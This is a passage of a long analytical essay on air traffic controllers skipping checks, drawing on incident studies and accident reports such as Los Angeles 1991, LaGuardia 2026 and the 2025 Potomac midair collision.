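The rule that recording stops at a reportable event may matter more than any of this. Henry reports that such events occurred in 6–10% of observations in the early field trials. If 100 one-hour sessions each contained two errors, and in eight sessions one of those errors led to an incident, then 4% of the 200 errors would have led to an incident. A survey that left out those eight sessions would miss all of these harmful errors, a larger share than the 2% of errors that led to an undesired state in Finland. The real effect may be smaller, because many reportable events are minor and some begin with a pilot's mistake.

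Collisions are far too rare for any survey to measure how often they happen. The NOSS archive holds more than 6,000 observations. If these covered 6,000 hours without a collision, the statistical rule of three would let us conclude, with 95% confidence, only that collisions happen less than once in 2,000 hours. A centre with 20 positions staffed day and night works 2,000 hours in about four days, so on this evidence alone we couldn't rule out a collision there every four days. We know from accident records that collisions are much rarer than that, but we can't tell from those records how much each skipped check contributes to the risk.

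Surveys are much better suited to measuring how often people check than how often errors get through. In the invented example of two people who each check a fifth of the items, about one item in 1,500 gets through with an error, so an observer might watch for weeks without seeing one. But after watching 100 items, the observer would know what share each person checks to within about eight percentage points, and could calculate the error rate from that.

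To measure how often controllers skip a check, observers would have to count every occasion on which one was due. NOSS results are mostly errors per hour. The Finnish report, for example, gives one missed readback error but not the number of readbacks that controllers listened to. Day 2 Day records how consistently a controller uses a technique, but "sometimes" could mean one time in ten or nine times in ten. To find out how far it relies on luck, a tower could start with the runway, where an observer can usually see a controller look up, and count the landing clearances and how many of them followed a scan.

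## Twenty-seven incident reports: beliefs that went unchecked

Incident reports cover the harmful errors that surveys of normal shifts leave out. Gyles and Bearman searched one large air traffic service provider's database for runway incursions, losses of separation, and cases in which aircraft stayed far enough apart but the controller hadn't ensured that they would. They found 231 reports attributed to controllers.

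They wanted to know how controllers tell each other that safety has replaced efficiency as the main goal, so they kept only the 27 reports that involved more than one controller. The reports filled 270 pages and covered 118 minutes of work in towers, approach units and en-route centres. Gyles, who has more than 35 years' experience in air traffic control, listed the actions in each report in order and matched each one to a plan and a goal.

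The paper describes three of the incidents in detail. Each seems to have begun with a belief that a short check would have corrected.

### A heavy aircraft taken for a medium one

An approach controller was lining up a Dash 8 turboprop behind an Airbus A330. The A330 belongs to the heavy wake category, so the Dash 8 had to stay at least 5 miles behind it. The controller thought the A330 was a medium aircraft and aimed for 4 miles.

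At 10:37:43, the controller lifted the Dash 8's speed restriction to close the gap, and 85 seconds later told its pilot to maintain at least 210 knots. At 10:41:16, the controller sent the pilot to the tower's frequency. The Dash 8 was then 6 miles behind the A330 and closing at 70 knots. A minute later it was 4.9 miles behind, a loss of separation.

The approach controller now realised the mistake and told the tower controller, who asked whether the Dash 8's pilot had the A330 in sight. The approach controller hadn't arranged pilot-applied visual separation, the only arrangement that allowed a gap of less than 5 miles. The tower controller arranged it at 10:42:40, which made the existing gap of 4.6 miles legal.

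The A330's radar label showed an "H" for heavy. Reading it would have taken a few seconds, and the controller had four and a half minutes between the first speed instruction and the loss of separation. Readbacks couldn't help, because the pilot could repeat every instruction correctly and still end up too close. When the tower controller took over, the gap was legal but due to fall below 5 miles in about 51 seconds. The tower controller doesn't seem to have questioned it before the approach controller called. The mistake could have saved at most the time it takes to fly one mile, or 24 seconds at 150 knots.

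Wake spacing seems to depend heavily on controllers' own checks. *Loss of separation between aircraft in Australian airspace* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2013) analysed 531 events reported to the bureau between January 2008 and June 2012. Controllers' actions contributed to 83% of wake separation losses, compared with 55% of all losses. Of the 11 wake losses under tower control, at least seven went undetected until the aircraft were too close.

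### Two aircraft for one runway

In another incident, an approach controller was handling a Boeing 737 and a Beechcraft 76, a light twin-engined trainer on a practice approach that would not end in a landing. Both aircraft were approaching the same runway, but the controller believed they were using different ones and expected the tower to keep them apart by eye if necessary.

The controller cleared the 737 for a visual approach at 03:56:58 and the trainer for its practice approach 20 seconds later. As quoted in the paper, only the trainer's clearance named a runway. If the controller had named a runway for the 737, its pilot would either have objected, exposing the mistake, or accepted the other runway, removing the conflict. Naming the runway takes about a second, much like the words Frankfurt's controllers leave out. The radar labels could also show the arrival runway.

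The tower controller noticed the problem three and a half minutes later. At 04:00:21 the aircraft were 5.7 miles apart, and the minimum was 3. Ten seconds later, the tower controller asked whether to break the trainer off early or whether it would stay ahead of the 737. The approach controller admitted having thought the 737 was going to the other runway and asked the tower to break off the trainer. The tower controller asked for a heading, was told 360, and turned the trainer north.

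At 04:01:07, the tower controller decided that this turn wasn't enough and proposed a heading of 330, with the trainer also stopping its climb at 2,000 feet so that it could speed up and move away faster. The approach controller agreed five seconds later. The aircraft still came within 3 miles of each other.

### Two turboprops closing at 30 knots

Two Dash 8s were about 30 miles from their departure airport, both at 18,000 feet and heading for the same point. The departure controller offered both to the en-route controller, who accepted each within a second, the later one at 15:15:53. At 15:16:26, the departure controller told the first pilot to change to the en-route frequency.

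Four seconds later, a conflict alert appeared on the en-route controller's display. The aircraft were closing at 30 knots. The departure controller had just begun to transfer the second aircraft when the en-route controller called at 15:16:39 to say the two were closing and "you need to do something before they call". At 15:16:43, the departure controller turned the second aircraft away. The two came no closer than 5.2 miles, and the minimum was 5 miles. At 30 knots, they would have closed the remaining 0.2 miles in 24 seconds.

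The call came just before the departure controller finished the transfer. After the transfer, the second pilot would have been changing frequency, and for a few seconds neither controller could have given that pilot an instruction.

The paper doesn't report what the departure controller believed, but sending both aircraft onwards makes sense only if the controller expected them to stay far enough apart. The controller could have checked this by comparing the ground speeds on the two labels or measuring the gap twice. A single look might not have been enough, because at a steady closing speed of 30 knots the gap would have shrunk by only 0.3 miles between the second handoff and the alert. The en-route controller could have made the same check before accepting the aircraft. Accepting them within a second left little time for that, although the controller may have looked at them beforehand.

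| Incident | Probable belief | Check that would have exposed it | Who caught it | Closest distance given | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330 and Dash 8 | The A330 was a medium aircraft | Reading the "H" on the label | The approach controller, once separation was lost | 4.6 miles | 5 miles |
| 737 and trainer | They were using different runways | Naming the 737's runway, or reading it on the label | The tower controller, by asking a question | Under 3 miles | 3 miles |
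| Two Dash 8s | They would stay far enough apart | Comparing speeds, or measuring the gap twice | The en-route controller, after a conflict alert | 5.2 miles | 5 miles |

### Shortcuts or plain mistakes?

These incidents can be read as examples of Hollnagel's rules of thumb, but that is an interpretation. Gyles and Bearman coded goals, plans and actions, not skipped checks or controllers' reasons for skipping them. For example, the approach controller who expected the tower to separate the 737 and the trainer may have been relying on "It will be checked later by someone else", and the tower controller did check.

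Other explanations fit the transcripts equally well. The controller who took the A330 for a medium aircraft may not have looked at the label, may have misread it, or may have confused the aircraft with another flight. The controller would have saved effort only in the first case. In Yeung's Hong Kong survey, most errors were slips.

The controllers also seem to have had no doubts, so nothing prompted them to look again or add room. If Hollnagel's principle covers people who never considered a check, it describes habits as well as choices, and it becomes even harder to refute.

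The ATSB figures give the principle some indirect support. Half of the events to which controllers contributed involved errors of monitoring or checking. High workload was by far the most common condition behind controllers' errors, as Hollnagel would expect. But nobody had investigated most of these events in depth, and the ATSB had no figures for how often controllers worked under equally high workload without losing separation.

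Hollnagel also expects small adjustments to combine. An Australian loss of separation between a 737 and an A330 illustrates this better than the three incidents above, each of which could have arisen from one wrong belief and a late correction. The ATSB attributed the loss of separation to a series of events that would have been minor individually. When the approach controller transferred the 737 to the tower, it was closer to the Dash 8 ahead than the rules allowed without coordination. The 737 also flew part of the approach too fast, and its crew didn't tell the tower. A trainee tower controller then expected the A330 to pass further from the 737 than it did.

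### When safety becomes the main goal

In 24 of the 27 reports, Gyles and Bearman found a total of 27 exchanges in which controllers changed the main goal from efficiency to safety. In two of the other three, nobody noticed the problem until afterwards. In the third, a controller changed goals without telling anyone.

| What the controllers talked about | Exchanges | Ideal length | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
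| The new goal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A new plan | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| A new action | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 27 | 13 | 14 |

The ideal length for an exchange was one statement, one reply and one action. The paper's abstract says nearly half were longer, but its table shows 14 of 27, just over half.

Only the call about the two turboprops counted as naming the new goal. In the other 26 exchanges, controllers had to work out from a new plan or action that their colleague was now worried about safety. Gyles and Bearman find this concerning because a listener may infer the wrong goal when the aircraft are seconds from a collision.

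Gyles also had to infer the goals, so the moment of the switch is uncertain. In the runway incident, he coded the main goal as efficiency until 04:01:07, although the approach controller had asked for the trainer to break off about 24 seconds earlier. He reasoned that a controller who had put safety first would normally have removed the second aircraft, or ensured separation by giving the trainer both a heading and a height. But the approach controller may already have been trying to keep the aircraft apart and chosen too small a turn.

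The one explicit call is also borderline, since "you need to do something" doesn't mention safety. A second researcher recoded six of the 27 reports and agreed well with Gyles (a kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). This shows that two people can apply the coding consistently, but not that the controllers had those goals in mind.

Switching to safety is different from becoming more thorough, because a controller with four seconds to turn an aircraft must put safety first but can prepare very little. The time to be thorough was earlier, when the controllers still had minutes to read a label or name a runway.

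For the same reason, the shortest exchange isn't always the best. Some of the long exchanges contained apologies or irrelevant details, which took time and helped nobody. But the tower controller who asked whether the Dash 8's pilot could see the A330 needed the answer to know how to restore separation, and in the runway incident, a question exposed the false belief. Counting turns of speech doesn't distinguish useful checks from apologies. The study also didn't test whether aircraft came closer together when the exchange was longer.

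### Safety as a constraint

In *Goal trade-offs in air traffic control*, Gyles and Bearman (2026) sort trade-offs between goals into sacrificial, prioritised and balanced forms. The switch to safety in an emergency is sacrificial. They argue that controllers treat goals as constraints and look for a plan that satisfies them, rather than weighing goals against each other and picking the option with the highest total value.

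This account fits the A330 incident. A 4-mile gap met the constraint the controller believed applied, so the plan looked both safe and efficient. On this view, the controller did not knowingly give up any safety. The error was in the information used to set the constraint, and a controller more committed to safety could have made the same mistake.

Controllers can also recognise that a constraint is under threat and still act too late. Gyles and Bearman, in *Applying the Model of Expert ATC Decision-Making*, analyse an incident in which a Boeing 787 caught up with an Airbus A320 on final approach. The controller relied on speed instructions, with visual separation by the tower or the pilot as a backup. Both attempts to arrange visual separation failed. The aircraft were flying in instrument conditions, which the controller may not have taken into account. The controller put safety first only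 when the gap was down to 3.1 miles, and sent the 787 around too late to prevent a loss of separation.

The controller had no preset point at which to stop trying to save the landing. *Applying the Model of Expert ATC Decision-Making* recommends choosing an event in advance that will trigger a deliberate review of the plan. Suppose the minimum gap is 3 miles, the second aircraft is catching up at 60 knots and an instruction to go around takes 20 seconds to have an effect. The gap will shrink by a third of a mile in that time, so the controller has to give the instruction before the gap falls to about 3.3 miles. An instruction given at 3.1 miles would be too late, because the gap would reach the minimum in six seconds.

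A trigger like this would help a controller who is watching the gap and hoping it will hold, but it would not have helped with the A330, because the controller would have set it for a 4-mile minimum.

### What a set of failures leaves out

All 231 reports describe something that went wrong, so they can't show how often controllers misjudge an aircraft's type or leave a label unread and nothing happens. The surveys of normal shifts suggest that such lapses usually have no consequences.

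The restriction to incidents with more than one controller removed 204 reports (88% of the total). As a result, the remaining 27 include unusually many cases where a colleague spoke up, and they don't show how reliably colleagues catch mistakes. Investigators wrote the reports and may have chosen transcripts and screenshots that suited their own explanation. Gyles worked for the provider until July 2020, which probably helped him understand the incidents but also makes him less of an outsider.

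In the broader ATSB data, 30% of losses of radar separation in the airspace around airports went undetected until the aircraft were already too close. Controllers noticed about 22% beforehand by watching the traffic, and conflict alerts revealed another 22%. On runways, controllers failed to detect 56% of losses of separation in advance. These data also cover only failures, so they exclude every conflict that a controller spotted early enough to prevent.

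In the same data, the ATSB found about six losses of separation a year with an elevated risk of collision. Gyles and Bearman attribute six potentially catastrophic losses a year to Australian controllers, but the ATSB's count includes losses caused by pilots. Controllers contributed to roughly 65 of the 118 or so losses of separation each year. Events involving only pilots' actions were more likely to carry some or elevated risk (19%) than those involving controllers' actions (11%), so controllers probably contributed to about half of the six, or fewer. In almost 90% of all losses, the risk of collision was minimal or nil.

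More recent Australian reports use different measures. Airservices Australia's *Board Chair and Interim CEO’s report* counts zero "significant attributable safety occurrences" at the country's civil air traffic service in 2023–24. A count of only significant events can be zero even in a year with dozens of smaller losses of separation, so it reveals little about everyday checking. The Department of Infrastructure's *Australian National Aviation Safety Plan Annual Report* (2026) describes air navigation safety as stable in 2024–25, but finds no consistent downward trend in midair collisions and separation events.

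### Wording for urgent calls

Gyles and Bearman propose that a controller who sees two aircraft losing separation should begin the call to a colleague with a fixed phrase such as "safety alert". The caller would then name the problem and the two aircraft, say what has to happen, and add "immediately" if it is urgent. Controllers have no equivalent of the pilot's "Mayday" for telling each other that two aircraft are getting too close.

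Australian controllers already use "safety alert" with pilots. SKYbrary's *B738 / B738, vicinity Sydney Australia, 2023* describes a 737 that abandoned its landing while another 737 was taking off. A colleague in the tower became uncomfortable with the distance between them and advised the controller to issue a safety alert and turn the first aircraft away. The controller then said "safety alert" on the radio. The phrase would be familiar, and it takes about a second to say.

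The second half of the proposed call is more debatable. A controller who tells a colleague to turn an aircraft right may not know what other traffic is there. In the turboprop incident, the en-route controller described the conflict and left the solution to the departure controller, who turned the second aircraft within four seconds. Gyles and Bearman rate that exchange as ideal, although the caller proposed no particular turn. It might be safer to name an action only if the caller can see that the way is clear, or if there is a standard procedure such as a go-around. The paper also prefers a standard procedure where one applies.

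Gyles and Bearman haven't tested the wording, but they suggest using it in training for compromised separation, where instructors could compare it with ordinary calls. After the Sydney incident, Airservices Australia told the ATSB (2024) that it would add night-time go-arounds to that training, along with defensive controlling techniques for go-arounds. Better wording can speed up a recovery only after a controller has seen the problem. It would not have helped in the two reports where nobody noticed the problem until afterwards, or during the four and a half minutes when the approach controller mistook an A330 for a medium aircraft.

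## Two runway collisions: Los Angeles 1991 and LaGuardia 2026

In most of the incidents Gyles and Bearman collected, a controller spotted the mistake and told a colleague, but in two American runway collisions nobody corrected the mistake in time. At Los Angeles in February 1991, a controller placed a commuter aircraft on a runway at night and then cleared a Boeing 737 to land there. At New York's LaGuardia Airport in March 2026, a controller cleared an airliner to land and then cleared a fire truck to cross in front of it. Both cases are hard to explain with Hollnagel's principle, because both controllers seem to have forgotten an aircraft, and forgetting has no obvious benefit.

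### Los Angeles: three Metroliners and one missing strip

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Runway Collision of USAir Flight 1493, Boeing 737 and Skywest Flight 5569* (1991), records the local controller's radio calls to the second. SkyWest 5569 was a Metroliner, a small turboprop, with ten passengers and two pilots. At 18:03:38 its crew told the controller they were at taxiway 45 and would like to take off from there. Commuter crews often did this because they didn't need the full length of the runway. She later testified that she had not heard the words "at forty five".

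At 18:04:44, the controller told the SkyWest crew to taxi onto runway 24 left and wait, because another aircraft was going to cross further down. Wings West 5006, the crossing aircraft, was also a Metroliner, and its crew had left her frequency by accident. She called it four times in 41 seconds. When the crew came back, she cleared them to cross at 18:05:16 and mentioned that traffic would hold in position, so she still knew then that SkyWest was on the runway. Thirty-seven seconds later, at 18:05:53, she cleared the USAir 737 to land on the same runway.

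A third Metroliner, Wings West 5072, reported ready for take-off at 18:06:08. The controller had no flight progress strip for it. She asked the crew where they were and consulted her supervisor, and a search found the strip misfiled at the clearance delivery position. The 737 touched down at about 18:07. Its first officer saw the SkyWest aircraft only as he lowered the nose. The collision killed all 12 people in the SkyWest aircraft and 22 in the 737, and another passenger died a month later.

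The NTSB concluded that the controller forgot SkyWest while she was trying to reach Wings West 5006, and then mistook Wings West 5072, waiting in plain view on a taxiway, for SkyWest. Her strips were consistent with the mistake because she had one for SkyWest but none for Wings West 5072, and she could see one waiting Metroliner. With both strips, she would have had two Metroliners to account for but seen only one, and might have asked where the other was.

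She had issued the landing clearance 15 seconds before Wings West 5072 called, so the search for the strip can't have distracted her into giving it. But she spent part of the last minute before the collision on that search, when a look at the runway might still have saved the SkyWest crew and passengers.

### What the tower had removed

The FAA's 1988 national standards required the ground controller to obtain each departing flight's strip, check it, mark it and pass it on. If the aircraft would take off from an intersection, the ground controller had to write down which one. At Los Angeles, however, under a local supplement of January 1990, there was "no strip marking required of ground control", and the strips went straight from clearance delivery to the local controller.

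The tower made the change to reduce the ground controller's workload. The local controller then had to work out from the radio and the view outside where each aircraft would enter the runway, and remember it. The change also removed a chance to catch misfiled strips. A ground controller who needed the strip for Wings West 5072 would have noticed it was missing when the crew asked to taxi, well before they reached the runway.

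Managers testified that the tower complied with the national standards, because these required only that a strip go to the "appropriate position". The NTSB disagreed. FAA evaluators had visited the tower in July 1989 and February 1990, and monitored control positions for 12 hours on the second visit, but they did not report that anything essential was missing. Surveys of normal shifts could miss the same kind of problem, because they don't count omissions that the local procedure permits.

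In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cited the tower's management for failing to provide redundancy comparable to the national standards, then the FAA's Air Traffic Service for poor direction and oversight. It treated the controller's loss of awareness as a result of those failures. It also called the FAA's expectation of flawless human performance unrealistic.

I find this mostly convincing, but the report is inconsistent about how busy she was. It describes the workload as normal and the staffing as adequate, but also calls her combination of duties, which included helicopter traffic, "abnormally burdensome". Both descriptions may be fair. She had only seven aircraft on her frequency at the time of the collision, but the NTSB counted more than 60 transmissions in 3 minutes and 43 seconds, or about one every 3.7 seconds.

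Other safeguards were also weak that night. The intersection was 3,900 feet from the tower, behind the glare of lights on a terminal roof. When investigators parked another Metroliner in the same place, its lights blended with those of the runway. The 737's first officer testified, "It wasn't there. It was invisible." If he and the captain were already on the controller's frequency, they could have heard her put SkyWest on their runway, but he recalled no such call. The NTSB cites a NASA study of near-collisions in the air, which found that pilots under air traffic control may leave part of the looking and listening to the controller. Hollnagel's rule of thumb "It has been checked earlier by someone else" describes this well.

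The ground radar display at the controller's position was out of service. In 1986, the FAA had ordered towers to use such radar every night instead of only in poor visibility, and the old equipment at Los Angeles began to break down more often. The maintenance manager proposed going back to occasional use to make it last, but the tower manager refused, and the replacement was delayed. A decision in favour of thoroughness had therefore helped wear out a safety backup. The NTSB thought a working display probably would not have prevented the collision, because a controller who believed the runway was empty had no reason to study that part of the screen.

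### LaGuardia: 20 seconds

On the night of 22 March 2026, two controllers were on duty in LaGuardia's tower: a local controller and a ground controller who was also controller in charge. At 23:31:42, a crew declared an emergency near one of the terminals. While the ground controller dealt with it, the local controller took over the radio calls on both frequencies. Seven emergency vehicles set out and needed to cross runway 4. The table, based on the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), gives times before the collision, which occurred at about 23:37:24.

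| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 137 | The local controller clears the Air Canada Express jet to land, 5 miles out |
| 97 | Truck 7 calls the tower, but another transmission blocks the call |
| 63 | Truck 7 tries again, then arranges for Truck 1 to call instead |
| 40 | The controller asks which vehicle needs to cross |
| 33 | Red lights come on where the taxiway meets the runway |
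| 28 | Truck 1 answers, and then asks to cross with the others |
| 20 | The controller clears them to cross; the jet is 130 feet up and 4,400 feet from the crossing |
| 17 | Truck 1 reads back the clearance and starts to move |
| 12 | The controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, and immediately afterwards tells Truck 1 to stop |
| 7 | The jet's main wheels touch down; Truck 1 has passed the holding line at about 24 mph |
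| 4 | The controller tells Truck 1 to stop again |
| 3 | The red lights go out |
| 2 | Truck 1 enters the runway at 30 mph |

The jet hit the truck at roughly 90 knots. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital, six of them with serious injuries.

The NTSB has not issued a probable cause for the LaGuardia collision, so everything known about the sequence of events is preliminary. In late August 2026, the final report was about six months away, according to *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash*, a CNN story published by KSL.

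### A silent alarm and a red light

LaGuardia had a surface surveillance system that combines radar with transponder signals and warns controllers of conflicts on the runway. None of the seven vehicles carried a transponder, so the system tracked them by radar alone. They were standing close together, and their radar returns kept merging and separating, so the display showed two targets instead of seven. According to AIN (2026), an aviation news service, neither target appeared to move onto the runway, and the system predicted no collision. The trade publication FOD News reports that federal regulators had flagged this gap in surveillance a year earlier.

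An alert might have gained only a few seconds. According to Michigan Public's *An air traffic controller was juggling extra roles* (2026), the controller first told the truck to stop about eight seconds after it began to move and nine seconds before the cockpit recording ended. Based on the speeds in the preliminary report, the truck was still around 300 feet from the runway at that point and could have stopped.

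The truck's turret operator told investigators that he heard "stop stop stop" but didn't know whom it was meant for. He realised the call was for his crew only when he heard "Truck 1", and then noticed that they were already on the runway. In the audio that KSL quotes, the controller says "stop" five times before the call sign. The controller had just been talking to another aircraft, so a listener could easily have thought he was still addressing it.

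The system only had to track the landing jet to switch on the red lights, so they didn't depend on transponders in the trucks. The lights came on while Truck 1 was standing still, 460 feet from the runway, and stayed on for about 30 seconds. They went out three seconds before the collision because the system is designed to turn them off just before an aircraft reaches each crossing. By then the truck was almost at the runway's edge.

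No one has yet explained why the crew drove towards red lights. They may have been looking elsewhere, or they may have taken the controller's clearance as proof that the runway was safe. If they relied on the clearance, it led them to disregard lights meant to protect against this kind of controller error.

### Forgetting is not a bargain

Unlike a lapse, a trade-off means knowingly giving up some certainty to save time or effort. If somebody had asked the Los Angeles controller at 18:05:50 whether runway 24 left was clear, she would presumably have said yes, whereas a controller making a trade-off would have said "probably" or looked.

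The best evidence for a lapse is her own radio calls, which show that she knew about SkyWest and then, within 37 seconds, behaved as if she didn't. After a colleague had relieved her, she went back to the tower cab, asked the others to look for SkyWest and told the supervisor she believed USAir had hit it. Six weeks before the collision, a supervisor had seen her lose track of aircraft separation and use a wrong call sign, and had discussed it with her but arranged no further training. Those earlier errors suggest a weakness in her work that wasn't limited to the day of the collision.

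The controller had to make sure the runway was clear, and looking takes a few seconds. If she skipped the look because she was busy, she traded thoroughness for efficiency, as Hollnagel's principle describes. But she may have looked and seen nothing because of the glare and the distance.

At LaGuardia, the controller corrected himself without any alarm, which suggests that he knew about the jet and had briefly forgotten it. Afterwards he told a pilot, "We were dealing with an emergency earlier. I messed up." The case for a trade-off is stronger here than at Los Angeles. The fire crews had been trying to get through for over a minute, he was working two frequencies, and he cleared them within eight seconds of Truck 1's answer. He may have skipped a look at the runway to save time. If so, he was hurrying fire trucks to an emergency, and it would be odd to call that choosing efficiency over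 safety. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, warned against blaming distraction in what she called a "heavy workload environment".

The word "trade-off" would not help explain why these two controllers went wrong if every lapse were a trade-off by definition. That would follow from a reply Hollnagel could make, that attending to one aircraft always takes attention away from something else.

### Who decided to do without a backstop?

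The rate of lapses is predictable, even though nobody can say when the next one will come. Los Angeles handled 632,312 take-offs, landings and other movements in its last full year before the 1991 collision. Suppose, using invented rates, that a local controller there forgets an aircraft on a runway once in every 100,000 movements, or about six times a year. If a marked strip or a second person catches nine out of ten of these lapses, about one goes uncaught every 19 months. Without that check, all six go uncaught each year, although the controllers are just as careful as before. Most such lapses would not end in a collision, but whoever removes the check is responsible for multiplying the risk by ten.

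| Decision | What it saved | What it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles: ground controllers stop handling strips | Ground controllers' time | A second person's check on each departure |
| Los Angeles: aircraft wait on the runway at intersections after dark | Taxiing and time between movements | The controller's chance of seeing a forgotten aircraft |
| LaGuardia: two controllers on the midnight shift | Staff | A colleague free to watch the runway |
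| LaGuardia: fire trucks without transponders | Presumably the cost of fitting them | The surface alarm |

The strips are the clearest case of an organisational trade-off. To save work, the tower dropped a step that the national standards required, which fits "reduce redundancy" on Hollnagel's list of collective rules. Holding aircraft on the runway was also a trade-off, as the FAA's reaction to the accident shows. From 16 February 1991, about two weeks after the collision, the FAA banned controllers from holding aircraft at runway intersections at night and accepted the delays.

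However, the Los Angeles managers don't seem to have known what they were giving up, which counts against this reading. They thought they had moved some paperwork, and two FAA evaluations gave them no reason to think otherwise. People who see only the benefit of a change misjudge its risks, much as the two checkers who trusted each other misjudged how effective their checks were. Managers who can't see a risk need somebody to tell them what each step in the procedure is for, rather than the different priorities they would need if they had knowingly accepted it.

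Nobody has published a record of how the airport or the FAA decided about transponders at LaGuardia. Regulators had flagged the gap, so the information existed, but that doesn't show that anyone weighed the cost of the equipment against the risk. Every airport lacks some safeguard it could have bought, so a missing one doesn't by itself show that the organisation made a trade-off.

The evidence on staffing is better. Homendy said it is often standard for two people to do several controllers' jobs on the midnight shift, but questioned whether this made sense at an airport as busy as LaGuardia. Michigan Public reports that the agency's air traffic specialists had been concerned about the practice for years. LaGuardia had 33 controllers against a target of 37, so a shortage may have limited the managers' options. Positions were also combined at Washington when two aircraft collided there in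 2025.

### The two controllers who had gone home

In August 2026, it emerged that two other controllers had left work about an hour early. Funk (2026), in *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early*, quotes an unnamed government official as saying that both should still have been at work when the jet landed. ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) reports that the FAA wants to dismiss them. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called such departures timecard fraud.

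Controllers call this an "early shove". In NPR's *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (2026), the former LaGuardia controller Tom Lintner explains how it happens. Controllers generally work at a position for no more than two hours and then take a break. If the last break runs to the end of the shift, a manager can easily justify letting them go home when it starts. Lintner says the practice evolved through the culture of air traffic control but shouldn't continue.

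This practice fits Hollnagel's idea much better than the lapse itself does. It is common, the gain is immediate, and on nearly every night the people who have left aren't needed. It also involves both levels, since the controllers choose to leave and managers let them.

It is unclear whether this contributed to the collision. The official told Funk that the pair could have provided crucial backup once the tower became busy. But according to Lintner, controllers in their position might have been on a break and away from the window. Somebody would have had to call them up and brief them, and less than six minutes passed between the declared emergency and the collision. A hurried briefing can also go wrong, as one did at Frankfurt in 2011.

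According to AVweb's *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers*, investigators have not determined whether the absence or the staffing level contributed to the collision. The NTSB says that having two controllers in the tower was consistent with the normal midnight schedule. If the other two had stayed to the end of their shift and the same emergency had come an hour later, the same two people would have been in the tower without anyone having broken a rule.

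## Washington 2025: a routine shortcut in a midair collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Unlike the controllers at Los Angeles and LaGuardia, the controller on duty hadn't forgotten either aircraft. He had told the helicopter crew about the jet, they had said they could see it, and he had left them to stay clear of it. Washington's controllers did this so routinely that the collision fits Hollnagel's principle much better than the two runway accidents do.

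### How a pilot takes over the separation

Controllers at Reagan National normally have to keep a jet and a helicopter at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Pilot-applied visual separation removes both minimums. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, lists the steps the FAA requires. The controller tells a pilot where the other aircraft is, which way it is going, what type it is and, unless this is obvious, what it is about to do. The pilot must confirm that the aircraft is in sight. The controller then tells the pilot to maintain visual separation, or approves it if the pilot has already offered. If the two aircraft are converging, the controller must also tell the other crew about the traffic and that visual separation is being used.

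Visual separation saves the controller a lot of work. After a call and the pilot's answer, the controller can attend to other traffic instead of predicting whether the gap will stay large enough, measuring it again later, and holding or turning one of the two aircraft if it won't. But the controller no longer has a fixed distance at which they must step in, because the pilot decides how close is safe.

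### Why Reagan National came to depend on it

Helicopters flying south past the airport used Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the Potomac with a maximum height of 200 feet. Most jets landing towards the north use runway 1 and stay west of this path, but jets bound for runway 33 come in from the southeast and cross it. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path. The gap was smaller further out over the river.

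Controllers therefore could not provide 500 feet of vertical separation there, and sideways separation would have caused long waits. The airport accepted up to 36 arrivals an hour, or one every 100 seconds. A helicopter at 90 knots takes about 140 seconds to fly the 3.5 miles between the airport and the Wilson Bridge to the south, so at least one jet would usually land during each passage, with departures in between. A controller who insisted on radar separation would often have needed to hold the helicopter or send a jet around, and both require more radio calls.

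A former operations manager estimated that the tower relied on pilot-applied visual separation "99% of the time". Controllers can also keep aircraft apart by watching them from the tower, but he thought most were uncomfortable doing this because it was hard to judge a helicopter's position, especially at night. Wilson (2026), who led the investigators' work on the controllers' performance, says in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that controllers had an incentive to point out traffic and approve visual separation as early as possible.

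Helicopter crews also had an incentive to ask for visual separation, because a crew that couldn't see the traffic might have to wait. An Army instructor told the NTSB that he had sometimes asked for visual separation before he had found the other aircraft, if he knew it was too far away to matter. He expected to see it 15 to 20 seconds later. He said he had never taught this to anyone, but that he couldn't be the only one who did it.

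Some controllers were just as hasty. In November 2024, FAA auditors heard them tell airliners that a helicopter had them in sight before its crew had said so. Some controllers and helicopter crews had come to treat the sighting as a formality, although it was the only thing that made the arrangement safe.

### The last five minutes

On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both the runways and the helicopters. He had a queue of departures and too little room between arrivals. The approach controllers had agreed to deliver jets 4 miles apart at the runway, but nine of the 16 that had arrived since 20:15 were closer than that. To make room, the controller began asking crews bound for runway 1 to land on runway 33 instead. The first crew declined. The captain of the next flight, PSA Airlines flight 5342, told the first officer, "I really don't want to", but accepted because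 the crew had already worked out that the shorter runway was long enough.

The table gives times before the collision, which occurred at 20:47:59. Soper (2026), who led the investigators' air traffic control group, gives the distance at the time of the alert in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The rest comes from the NTSB.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
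|---|---|
| 293 | The jet's crew calls the tower, and the controller asks if they can use runway 33 |
| 260 | The controller clears them to circle to runway 33 and land |
| 117 | He tells the helicopter crew about a jet near the Wilson Bridge, 6.5 miles from them, "circling" to runway 33; poor reception removes that word |
| 109 | He approves visual separation, after the helicopter's instructor pilot reports the traffic in sight and asks for it |
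| About 90 | He now has 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters |
| 26 | The conflict alert starts, with the aircraft 1.6 miles apart |
| 20 | He asks the helicopter crew if they have the jet in sight |
| 19 | The jet's collision-avoidance system announces "Traffic, traffic" |
| 17 | He tells the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter presses the transmit button and blocks the words |
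| 15 | The instructor pilot reports an aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation again; the controller approves it |
| 6 | The instructor pilot tells the other pilot to come left |
| 5 | Another airliner calls, and the controller turns to it |
| 1 | The jet's crew sees the helicopter and pulls up |

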